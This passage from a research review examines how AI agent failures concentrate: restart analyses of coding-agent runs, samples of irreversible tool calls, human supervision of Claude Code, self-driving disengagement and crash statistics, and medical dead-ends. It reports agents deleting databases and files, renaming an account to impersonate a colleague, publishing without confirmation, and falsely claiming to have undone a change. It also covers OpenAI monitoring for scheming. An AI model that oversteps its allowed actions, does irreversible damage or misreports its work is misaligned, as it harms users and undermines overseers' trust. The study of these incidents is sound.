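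At step 6 the agent decided that another component, GridSpec, must handle the spacing, and searched for its file. None of the 32 restarts from there succeeded. The search was harmless, but by then the agent had committed to the wrong explanation. It stated that explanation in full at step 17, made its first edit at step 23 and hit its first visible failure at step 31. The run ended at step 57. The index was 0.95.

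A reviewer at step 6 would have seen an ordinary file search and would have needed to know the code to object to the reasoning behind it. One of 16 restarts from step 17 succeeded, so "no return" here means that recovery was unlikely but possible.

For comparison, a gradual failure on a task in SymPy, an algebra library, had an index of 0.20. The agent succeeded in six of eight restarts from step 5 and 20 of 32 from step 7, where it formed a mistaken idea about which function was producing invalid numbers. Its chance of success then fell gradually as it pursued the idea, until it reached the point of no return at step 28. Someone could have helped at almost any time in between, but no single step stood out as the time to intervene.

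### Comparing the curves with judges' labels

Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to read each failed run and mark the first mistake that led the task in the wrong direction. The models gave 162 labels and answered "no mistake" 26 times. Shen and colleagues then restarted the agent at least 16 times from just before and just after each labelled step.

The measured chance of success did not fall at 107 of the 162 labels (66%), and it fell by 0.2 or more at only nine. Seven labels coincided with the largest drop, 67 came before it, and 88 came after it, including 43 that came after the point of no return. In one run on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the agent's chance of success fell to zero at step 19, but none of the four models found a mistake.

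The two-thirds of labelled steps that showed no drop could still include mistakes. A mistake that the agent usually makes causes no drop, because the success rate before the step already reflects it. After the point of no return, the success rate is already too low to drop much further. Small drops are also hard to detect. With 16 restarts on each side, a real drop from 0.40 to 0.30 would look like no drop about a third of the time.

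The labels would still be modestly better than random picks for choosing which steps to review. Steps within one step of the best judges' labels accounted for 16% of the loss, compared with 4% around a randomly chosen step. On a subset of 30 runs, a person with a software-engineering background did about as well as the best judges, with 14%.

The two newest judges also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Some of those may have been real mistakes that the agent later fixed, but a supervisor who stopped the agent whenever a judge marked a mistake would interrupt many runs that would have succeeded.

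### What restarting gains

If a run has gone wrong, the agent could abandon it and start the task again with its remaining steps. Shen and colleagues defined the restart point as the first step at which starting again would beat carrying on by at least 0.10. They calculated that restarting there would raise the success rate on the tasks they studied from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the largest drop would raise it to 56%, and restarting at the certified point of no return would raise it to 53%. Restarting at the step a judge labelled would lower it by three to eight percentage points, depending on the judge.

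This comparison favours the measured restart points, because it assumes that they are never used to restart a run that would have succeeded. The judges' labels lose some successes, because a good run is restarted whenever a judge marks a mistake in it. Among failed runs, restarting at the step labelled by either of the two newest judges would succeed 32% of the time, compared with 29% at the measured restart points. Restarting every failed run at step 10 would succeed 37% of the time. Knowing that a run will fail therefore seems more useful than knowing exactly where it went wrong.

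Shen and colleagues also actually restarted the 30 runs that had a restart point. Of 240 fresh attempts, 39% succeeded, compared with their estimate of 26% for carrying on. In 13 of these runs, the restart point was step 0, so restarting was the same as starting normally. It didn't improve the results in those runs, where 26% of the fresh attempts succeeded, compared with an estimate of 27%. In the other 17 runs, 49% of the fresh attempts succeeded, compared with an estimate of 25% for carrying on.

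A working system has to decide whether to stop a run without knowing how it will end. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure from the visible part of a run. At the setting they chose, it wrongly stops about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Their restart method raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 66.6% to 71.8%, using the same 27-billion-parameter model as Shen and colleagues. A cold restart, in which the agent starts from nothing, reached only 66.8%. Wang, Lyu and colleagues note that a failing run may still contain useful edits, which a cold restart discards.

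*SWE-Replay* (2026) also reuses part of earlier runs, by branching new attempts off from intermediate steps. Compared with starting every attempt from scratch, this raised success rates on the same benchmark by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points and cost less. That fits with the curves of Shen and colleagues. In 26 of 47 failures, the agent's chance of success stayed roughly level until the largest drop, so the work before the drop was worth keeping.

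### Most failures fell outside the range studied

Shen and colleagues could trace a meaningful loss in the agent's chance of success only when that chance was reasonable to begin with. They therefore studied failures only on the 21 of 150 tasks that the main agent solved in two to six of its eight attempts. It solved 77 of the tasks in every attempt and 28 in none.

| Successes in eight runs | Tasks | Failed runs |
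|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 36 | 280 |
| 2 to 6 | 21 | 84 |
| 7 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 77 | 0 |

The runs that were split into sudden and gradual failures were therefore drawn from a group that makes up 22% of the agent's failures. The agent almost never solved 36 of the 150 tasks, and these accounted for about 74% of its failures. For the second agent, the range similarly contained 44 tasks but only 21% of failures. For both agents, failure depended more on the task than on what happened during a particular run.

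Eight runs are too few to show that an agent can't solve a task. An agent that solves a task one time in ten would still fail all eight runs 43% of the time. Even when an agent always fails, the cause may be one action that it always gets wrong, and a value curve cannot show this.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this with agents doing simulated office work for an online shop. They selected 62 runs in which the agent failed consistently, and had other models read each run and replace one action, after which the original agent carried on. As a control, they restarted the agent with its own original action, and it succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control. Five of the runs could not be repaired by any model.

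A single correction can therefore save many runs that would almost always fail. This is strong evidence that a few actions can decide a task, but these tasks were designed to make that likely. Each contained traps in which one overlooked fact, such as an updated refund policy, changed the right action. A single correction may not save a run on a programming task that requires skill the agent lacks. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to replace the last action instead of choosing which action to replace, its score fell by 17.1 points, so the timing of the correction also mattered.

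### Failures with more than one possible repair

An agent's failure can also have several possible fixes. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied teams of agents that search the web or solve maths problems. They divided each failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan, and had a model suggest a faulty step in each attempt. They changed the plan or an instruction at that step and re-ran the team three times from there.

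About 18% of the re-runs succeeded on two sets of harder web tasks, 28% on an easier set and 49% on the maths problems. The failed web runs contained between 2.5 and 4 attempts on average. Ma and colleagues found that separate changes could each repair the same failure. They also reviewed 29 of the labelled runs in Who&When and considered the decisive step uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the agents had made several attempts, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error.

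Their results are weaker evidence about concentration than the value curves are. They did not re-run the teams from the same steps without a change, so some repairs may have been luck. Many tests were also inconclusive. On the harder web tasks, the share was 58% to 67%, often because the agents didn't carry out the new instruction. One browsing agent, for example, was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for doing so.

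*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method closer to the one Shen and colleagues used. The method resamples one step under the agent's usual policy, measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, and estimates how steps interact. It has been validated only on artificial examples with known causes. Direct measurements of how a real agent's chance of success falls within a run therefore come mainly from one study, which used two related models, one scaffold and one set of Python tasks.

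## Irreversible and high-risk actions by deployed agents

An agent's mistake may only waste time, as when it fixes the wrong bug, or it may do permanent damage, as when it deletes a live database. In a sample of nearly a million real agent actions, about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. News reports from 2026 describe agents destroying months of work within minutes or seconds. But no public dataset records losses well enough to show how much of the total harm comes from the worst few actions.

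### A sample of a million tool calls

For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses the Claude models. Each tool call counts as one step here. Claude read each call along with the conversation before it, and scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and a score of 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A high autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be working independently instead of following explicit instructions.

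Claude classified 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits because its manual checks found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%).

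Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and published average scores for some of them:

| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary-looking features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
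| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Whether an action can be undone doesn't determine how risky it is. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but it rarely does any harm. A developer can usually withdraw a faulty bug fix, but by then it may have broken the site for thousands of customers. The share of dangerous steps could therefore be higher or lower than the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions.

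The averages can also hide extreme cases. If 99 calls in a cluster score 1 and one scores 10, the average is 1.09. Anthropic left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous but unusual use might not appear. On the other hand, Anthropic suspects that many of the calls that seemed to steal data were security tests, and it couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

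The study also does not report how many irreversible actions went unsupervised. If supervision were equally common for all calls, about 0.2% of calls would be both irreversible and without a human in the loop. But companies may supervise agents that email customers more closely than agents that read files, or less closely.

### How people supervise longer runs

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns nearly doubled from under 25 minutes. The cutoff rose smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to let the agent work alone.

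People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Most of these stops and interruptions seem to have been about getting the task right, so they are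 weak evidence of how often anyone prevented lasting damage.

### From a rate per call to a rate per run

An irreversible action can be rare among calls but common among runs. If each call has the same independent chance $h$ of being irreversible, the chance that a run of $T$ calls contains at least one is

$$1-(1-h)^T$$

For realistic run lengths, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides figures from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100, and a typical session had about four prompts. With $h$ at 0.8%, the formula gives:

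| Calls in the run | Chance of at least one irreversible call | Average number of irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (an average prompt) | 8% | 0.08 |
| 40 (roughly a typical session) | 27% | 0.32 |
| 100 (an unusually long prompt) | 55% | 0.8 |
| 500 | 98% | 4 |

These figures are only illustrations, because the 0.8% comes from the public API and may not hold for Claude Code. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same formula to harmful actions and warns that their rate per step is poorly known and changes over time. Under the formula, the risk grows more slowly than the number of steps, although the paper describes it as growing faster. At 0.8%, doubling a run from 100 to 200 calls raises the chance from 55% to 80%.

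Irreversible calls are unlikely to be independent. An agent that answers customers may send an email in every run, while one that analyses data may never do anything irreversible. In runs of 100 calls, a rate of 0.8% means an average of 0.8 irreversible calls per run. At that rate, the share of runs with at least one irreversible call could be anywhere from 0.8%, if those runs consisted entirely of irreversible calls, to 80%, if no run had more than one.

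Sampling individual calls also gives long runs more weight. Suppose 100 coding runs make 100 calls each, none of them irreversible, and 100 customer-service runs make 10 calls each, one of which irreversibly sends an email. Then 0.9% of calls are irreversible, but half of the runs contain one. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where agents often make many calls in a row. Anthropic has no reliable way to link API calls into runs, so it couldn't correct for this.

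The rate may also be rising. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available tools that agents can connect to. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most supported medium-stakes work, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Download counts don't show how often agents called each tool.

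### An agent that renamed its own account

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which very few actions affected anything outside the agent. In a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex. It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

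The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed. Only two of the agent's 98 actions (2%), the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent. Both were mistakes, and a reviewer who looked only at actions of that kind would have had no others to read. Wang, Wen and colleagues picked this run as an illustration, so the 2% is not an estimate for other runs.

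An administrator could have restored the old name in seconds. But restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have restored the old name, because the account was part of the chat system. In a real company, colleagues might have kept sending the agent messages meant for Alex. A correction therefore has to clean up whatever the agent changed, as well as get the task back on course.

### Other counts of flagged or harmful actions

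IT Brief UK reports figures that OpenAI published after monitoring tens of millions of its internal coding-agent trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and many of those were deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own goals.

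An agent can destroy a database without pursuing a hidden goal, so a lack of scheming is only partly reassuring. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a survey of real incidents, notes that the more severe harms it found, including database deletions and an infrastructure outage, may have come from simple failures of understanding.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting actual damage. It used a model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes found, 90.5% led only to lost effort or trust, 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. In another, an agent published a release without confirmation.

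The 11 cases differed from the rest in what they affected. They included five of the 49 episodes that damaged systems outside the project, but only one of about 1,040 that involved ordinary code or the task itself. The numbers are small, but they suggest that where an action takes effect helps predict whether anyone can undo it.

The total of 11 is uncertain, because the model's severity labels matched those agreed by two researchers only 64% of the time. If 1% of the 1,361 cases labeled easy to reverse were actually hard to reverse, the total would more than double. The method misses damage that no developer complained about in the conversation. Developers also corrected the agents during these sessions, so the same agents might do more damage without supervision.

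In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 public bug reports about coding tools. They rated 176 of these as high severity and 150 as critical, the top of a five-point scale. The critical share is 27%, several hundred times the share of hard-to-reverse cases that Tang and colleagues found. The two studies define severity differently, but much of the gap probably arises because people are more likely to file a report when they have lost a day's work than when an agent has misunderstood a request.

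### When one action does most of the damage

In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, Mallett (2026) reports that an agent running in the coding tool Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another incident, in which Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at more than 450 a second. Someone watching either agent would have had little time to understand what was happening before much of the damage was done.

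*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes a larger loss, the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the agent had access to the production server and deleted months of work. A similar command might have deleted a folder of test clips and done almost no harm.

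A single action can also cause most of the damage gradually. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a case in which a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month and duplicated some other services. The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400 instead of about $30. The database accounted for roughly $2,250 of that. Cancelling it on the first day would have limited its cost to about $12, so the choice was easy to reverse if someone knew about it.

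In other incidents, the damage came from several mistakes. A developer told an agent to add code to a live web service without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely claimed to have changed it back. It also added a software library that didn't work on that service, causing a crash. Blocking either change alone would have prevented only part of the damage.

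News reports are a poor guide to how common each pattern is. A database deleted in nine seconds is more newsworthy than a hundred small errors that slowly corrupt a company's records, and those errors may never be discovered. The incidents show that one action can do most of the damage, but not how often this happens.

### Whether the harm has a heavy tail

To find out whether a few actions account for most of the harm, researchers would need a list of losses, including small ones, measured in a common unit such as money, and the step that caused each loss. To estimate the risk of future losses, they would also need the number of runs or steps in which nothing went wrong.

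Public catalogues of agent incidents lack most of the data needed to show how concentrated irreversible and high-risk actions are. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of disclosed incidents and vulnerabilities. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI had acted, and 81 of those involved real harm. Too few sources reported the size of the financial loss or whether the damage could be reversed, so the analysis leaves out both. The registry also counts each record once, however many people were affected, and has no figures for how much people used the agents.

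*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, 72 of which caused harm in the wild. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. This rise is hard to interpret without data on how much agents were used. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people may also have used them more or reported a larger share of incidents.

Severity ratings don't solve the problem. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) extends the Lorenz curve to measure how concentrated severity is across AI incidents of all kinds, but its ratings only rank harms and don't show how many times worse one is than another. On Al Hasan and Biswas's scale, the $2,400 bill counts as critical, which is the top category, so a loss of $2.4 million could score no higher. The scale therefore couldn't distinguish the largest losses, which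 matter most for a heavy tail, from much smaller ones.

Exact losses for a few cases wouldn't be enough either. Suppose we knew the loss from each of the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in Tang and colleagues' study, and the losses seemed to follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5. The standard error would be about $1.5/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.45, so the true exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4. At 2.4, the worst 1% of losses would account for about 7% of the total, while below 1, the loss from a single incident could exceed all the others combined.

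*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses seem to be growing. It concludes that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if people make little effort to control the largest risks. That would make insurance much more expensive, because insurers would have to hold more money in reserve for the same average loss.

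There is still good reason to expect very unequal losses, because the damage from a mistaken deletion depends on what the agent can reach, which ranges from a scratch folder to a company's only copy of its records. *Scheming in the wild* similarly predicts that severity will depend on the tasks and resources that people entrust to agents. If so, restricting an agent's access could greatly reduce the worst losses even if the agent made as many mistakes as before.

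## Disengagements and rare dangerous events in self-driving cars

Some self-driving car companies publish both how many miles their cars drove and how often they crashed, a kind of record that is mostly missing for language-model agents. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles up to June 2026, or about one per 1.5 million miles. If its cars average 25 miles an hour and make ten decisions a second, that is one crash in roughly two billion decisions. The number of times a human driver took over during testing is a better-known statistic, but it is a poor guide to how often danger arises because it depends heavily on what each company counts.

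### What California counted as a disengagement

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements, which are switches from automated to human driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, limits disengagements to cases where a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or other concern. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains recent changes to the rules, instead describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of the automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones. Taking the wheel to park at a depot would count under the broader description but probably not under the narrower one.

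The companies write the reports, so in practice they decide which takeovers to include. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if both use identical software. Testing in a busy city centre will also produce more disengagements than testing in a quiet suburb. The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

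A single company's trend is hard to interpret for the same reasons. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, cites DMV data showing that Nuro's cars averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. Nuro's software may have got worse, but the company may also have moved to harder routes or told its drivers to be more careful.

The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, up from about 4.5 million the year before, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Companies do not have to report disengagements in simulation, on private roads or in other states. They also do not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which a commercial service requires, so the statistics leave out commercial driving.

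In a letter to Waymo, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) compared two figures that show how much the definition of a disengagement matters. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in over 600,000 miles in 2020, or about one per 29,000 miles. In a 2021 Reuters article, an anonymous former remote operator described having to disengage the system and intervene about 30 times a day, which is more than the whole company reported for the year. If that operator's cars covered 1,000 miles a day, which is only a guess, there was one intervention every 33 miles, more than 800 times the reported rate.

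The letter describes the reason for the discrepancy as unclear. Waymo may have reported only the takeovers it considered relevant to safety, while the operator counted every time a car needed help. The operator's account is also second-hand, and the letter doesn't give the mileage behind it. Still, the operator's way of counting is more useful for estimating how much work oversight requires, because a routine question takes up a person's time even if nobody is in danger.

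California's DMV has dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies will instead report system failures, cars that get stuck, hard braking, crashes and miles driven. The DMV announced the new rules on 28 April, and some take effect in stages.

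The DMV's February proposal defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour), with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. A car can record this automatically, so the counts should be easier to compare. However, a car may brake hard because someone else drove badly. Identifying system failures still requires judgement, because a company has to decide whether a malfunction kept the software from driving reliably. Software that works as intended but misreads a closed lane may not count as having malfunctioned.

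### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Crashes are a more direct measure of danger than takeovers, but the worst ones are so rare that a clean record may mean little. Suppose a car has the same small chance $p$ of a fatal crash on every mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If dangerous events occur at a rate of $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-pn}$. This chance is 5% when $pn = \ln 20$, or about 3, so a true rate above $3/n$ would give less than a 5% chance of no events. After $n$ miles without an event, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$ per mile.

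Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the human fatality rate at about one per 100 million miles and cite demands that self-driving cars be 2 to 100 times safer than human drivers. The table shows how many event-free miles each standard would take, and how long Waymo's fleet would need to drive them. It uses the fleet's four million miles a week, from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), and Waymo's estimate that human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles.

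| What the record should show | Event-free miles needed | Time at four million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Serious-injury crashes are no more common than with human drivers | 14 million | Under 4 weeks |
| Deaths are no more common than with human drivers | 300 million | 75 weeks |
| Deaths are 100 times rarer than with human drivers | 30 billion | 144 years |

California's test reports record 9 million miles a year, and at that rate it would take 33 years to reach 300 million. A single death would raise the required distance to about 474 million miles. Liu and Feng similarly conclude that validation could require hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

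The rule also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same. After a software update, a company can add the new miles to the old ones only if it assumes that the new version is at least as safe. Similarly, crash-free miles in Phoenix don't put an upper limit on the crash rate in a snowstorm.

The same arithmetic applies to language-model agents. If an agent completes 1,000 runs without destroying anything, its rate of destructive runs is probably below 0.3%. A company that starts 100,000 runs a month could still have up to 300 destructive ones.

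### The crash record so far

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Its cars had about three of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because three crashes over that distance make a true rate above 0.03 per million miles unlikely, and the human rate would be about 0.21. The count of serious crashes could rise, because Waymo sets crashes aside as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

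The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road-safety research group, found similar results in an outside study of about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

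These results are strong evidence about Waymo but weak evidence about other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that comparing crash rates requires mileage data, which only some operators publish. Its method covers every company that reports crashes to the federal government, but it can compare only the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen.

### Where the remaining dangers cluster

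Waymo's injury crashes are more concentrated in one type than human drivers' crashes are. Front-to-rear collisions make up 88 of about 183, or nearly half. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 169 such crashes out of 1,024, or a sixth. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected for human drivers. But the counts include crashes that other drivers caused, so they don't show where Waymo's software makes mistakes.

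The severity of crashes is also very uneven. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour, which usually means dents and scratches. Only about three crashes killed or seriously injured someone. This is what one would expect if a few crashes caused most of the harm, but testing for a heavy tail would require an estimate of the loss from each crash.

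California's disengagement reports are even less suited to that test. They describe where and under what conditions each takeover happened, so researchers can look for clusters by place or cause. But researchers would also need to know how often the cars passed through a junction to tell whether it is dangerous or merely busy. Even then, nobody knows whether a given takeover prevented an accident, or how bad that accident would have been.

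Recent freeway failures cluster by cause. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this to 5 November and reports that the next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo says nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and there was no collision.

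The company already knew about the problem. It had paused freeway rides in May, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars drove into closed work zones. After it resumed the rides, its cars entered another closure.

When three cars with the same software enter the same closure, they are probably repeating one mistake. The $3/n$ rule treats every mile as an independent test, so it can make a fleet's record look more informative than it is. A flaw may not show up in millions of ordinary miles and then affect many cars on the same day. Paoletto also mentions Waymo cars that stopped at intersections during a power outage, which can likewise affect many cars at once.

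When dangerous events have a known common cause, oversight is easier because one restriction can cover the whole fleet. The DMV could keep the cars away from freeway work zones without identifying the dangerous second of each drive, but this also prevented all the freeway trips that would have gone well. Waymo's favourable crash comparison is little help in judging whether that trade-off was worthwhile, because its human benchmark leaves out freeways.

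### Training and testing on critical moments

Dangerous events are also hard to learn from when they are rare. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity". Most driving data contain very little information about the events that matter for safety, so developers need far more data as those events become rarer. In their 2022 paper, they judged self-driving cars to be well behind human drivers. Waymo's record has since made that judgement out of date, but the statistical argument still holds.

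The argument concerns how software learns. During training, each recorded moment suggests a small change to the software, written $X$, and the program averages these suggestions. Liu and Feng divide the moments into critical ones, which make up a share $\rho$ of the total, and normal ones, whose suggestions average out to zero. Replacing every normal moment's suggestion with zero leaves the expected average unchanged but removes noise. If $\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$ is the variance with every suggestion included and $\sigma^2_{\text{crit}}$ the variance with only the critical ones, they show that

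$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{crit}}$$

The amount of data needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance. If one moment in a million is critical, ignoring the rest cuts the data needed by a factor of at least a million.

That factor is theoretical and depends on the assumption that normal moments are as noisy as critical ones. Liu and Feng consider this plausible early in training, when the software's responses are still largely random. If the suggested change from every normal moment were zero, leaving those moments out would save computing time but wouldn't make the average more precise.

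Choosing the critical moments is also harder than collecting crashes. Liu and Feng argue that the set of them must include near misses, because the software has to learn from its successes as well as its mistakes. When a drive ended in a crash, the set should also leave out the calm part before another road user did something dangerous.

A related method speeds up testing. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in a million simulated scenes. A tester can make this happen once in a thousand scenes and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is still correct on average, and the tester needs about a thousandth as many scenes to reach the same precision.

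The method becomes unreliable in complex traffic. If the simulation changes the behaviour of 20 drivers over several minutes, the weight used to correct each run is a product of many factors, and a few runs with very large weights can dominate the result. Liu and Feng note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most tests of this kind used short scenes with few other vehicles.

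Replaying a drive in a simulator can show which moments were critical, but a person supervising a car on the road has to recognize them as they happen or rely on an alert from the car.

### How much remote help driverless cars use

Driverless cars request remote help when they encounter something they can't interpret. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes, for example, a driverless truck that reaches an unusual road closure. A remote employee offers advice, and the truck follows that advice only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

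Waymo described a similar system in its reply to Senator Markey. Its agents answer requests from the cars instead of watching them drive. A car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed alone. Agents answer within seconds on average, but the car keeps driving in the meantime and resolves the vast majority of its questions before they reply. The car must avoid collisions without remote help, so remote assistance mainly covers situations in which the car can wait for an answer.

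In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet was giving over 400,000 rides a week. A week has 168 hours, so the staff time available per ride was at most about

$$\frac{70 \times 168 \times 60}{400{,}000} \approx 1.8 \text{ minutes}$$

Spread over four million miles, that is about 11 seconds per mile.

Agents probably spend well below 1.8 minutes per ride helping. Waymo has to staff for busy periods, so some agents will be idle at other times. The 70 agents also include the team that deals with crashes, police and towing, and some requests involve checking whether a car is clean. But the figure leaves out mechanics, supervisors and anyone who goes out to a stranded car.

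The staffing figure also doesn't show how often the cars get help. If each answer took ten seconds, agents who were busy half the time would answer about five requests per ride, while agents who were busy 5% of the time would answer about one every two rides.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to say, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo withheld its numbers as confidential business information, saying only that requests per mile have fallen over time. May Mobility argued that the figures change quickly and that companies don't measure them in a standard way. Disengagement reports were hard to compare for much the same reason.

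A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has nothing to prompt it to request help, like the agent that never notices the second configuration file. When a car does request help, the person who answers can be wrong. Waymo's cars can reject a remote agent's advice, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation into one that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

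## Critical moments and alerts in medical decision support

A doctor treating one patient makes a series of decisions and needs to know which ones could be fatal. Doctors screening a population examine thousands of people, most of them healthy, and need to know who should get a closer look. Software has had more success with screening than with treatment decisions. Researchers eventually find out which women in a screening programme had cancer, but they can't find out how a patient would have fared under a treatment the doctors didn't give.

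### Patients whom no treatment can save

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. This is stricter than an agent's point of no return, which assumes only that the agent carries on as usual. Fatemi and colleagues wanted to find treatments to avoid, because the patient records contain too little experimentation to identify the best one. If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate death, their rule allows it to be chosen at most 20% of the time.

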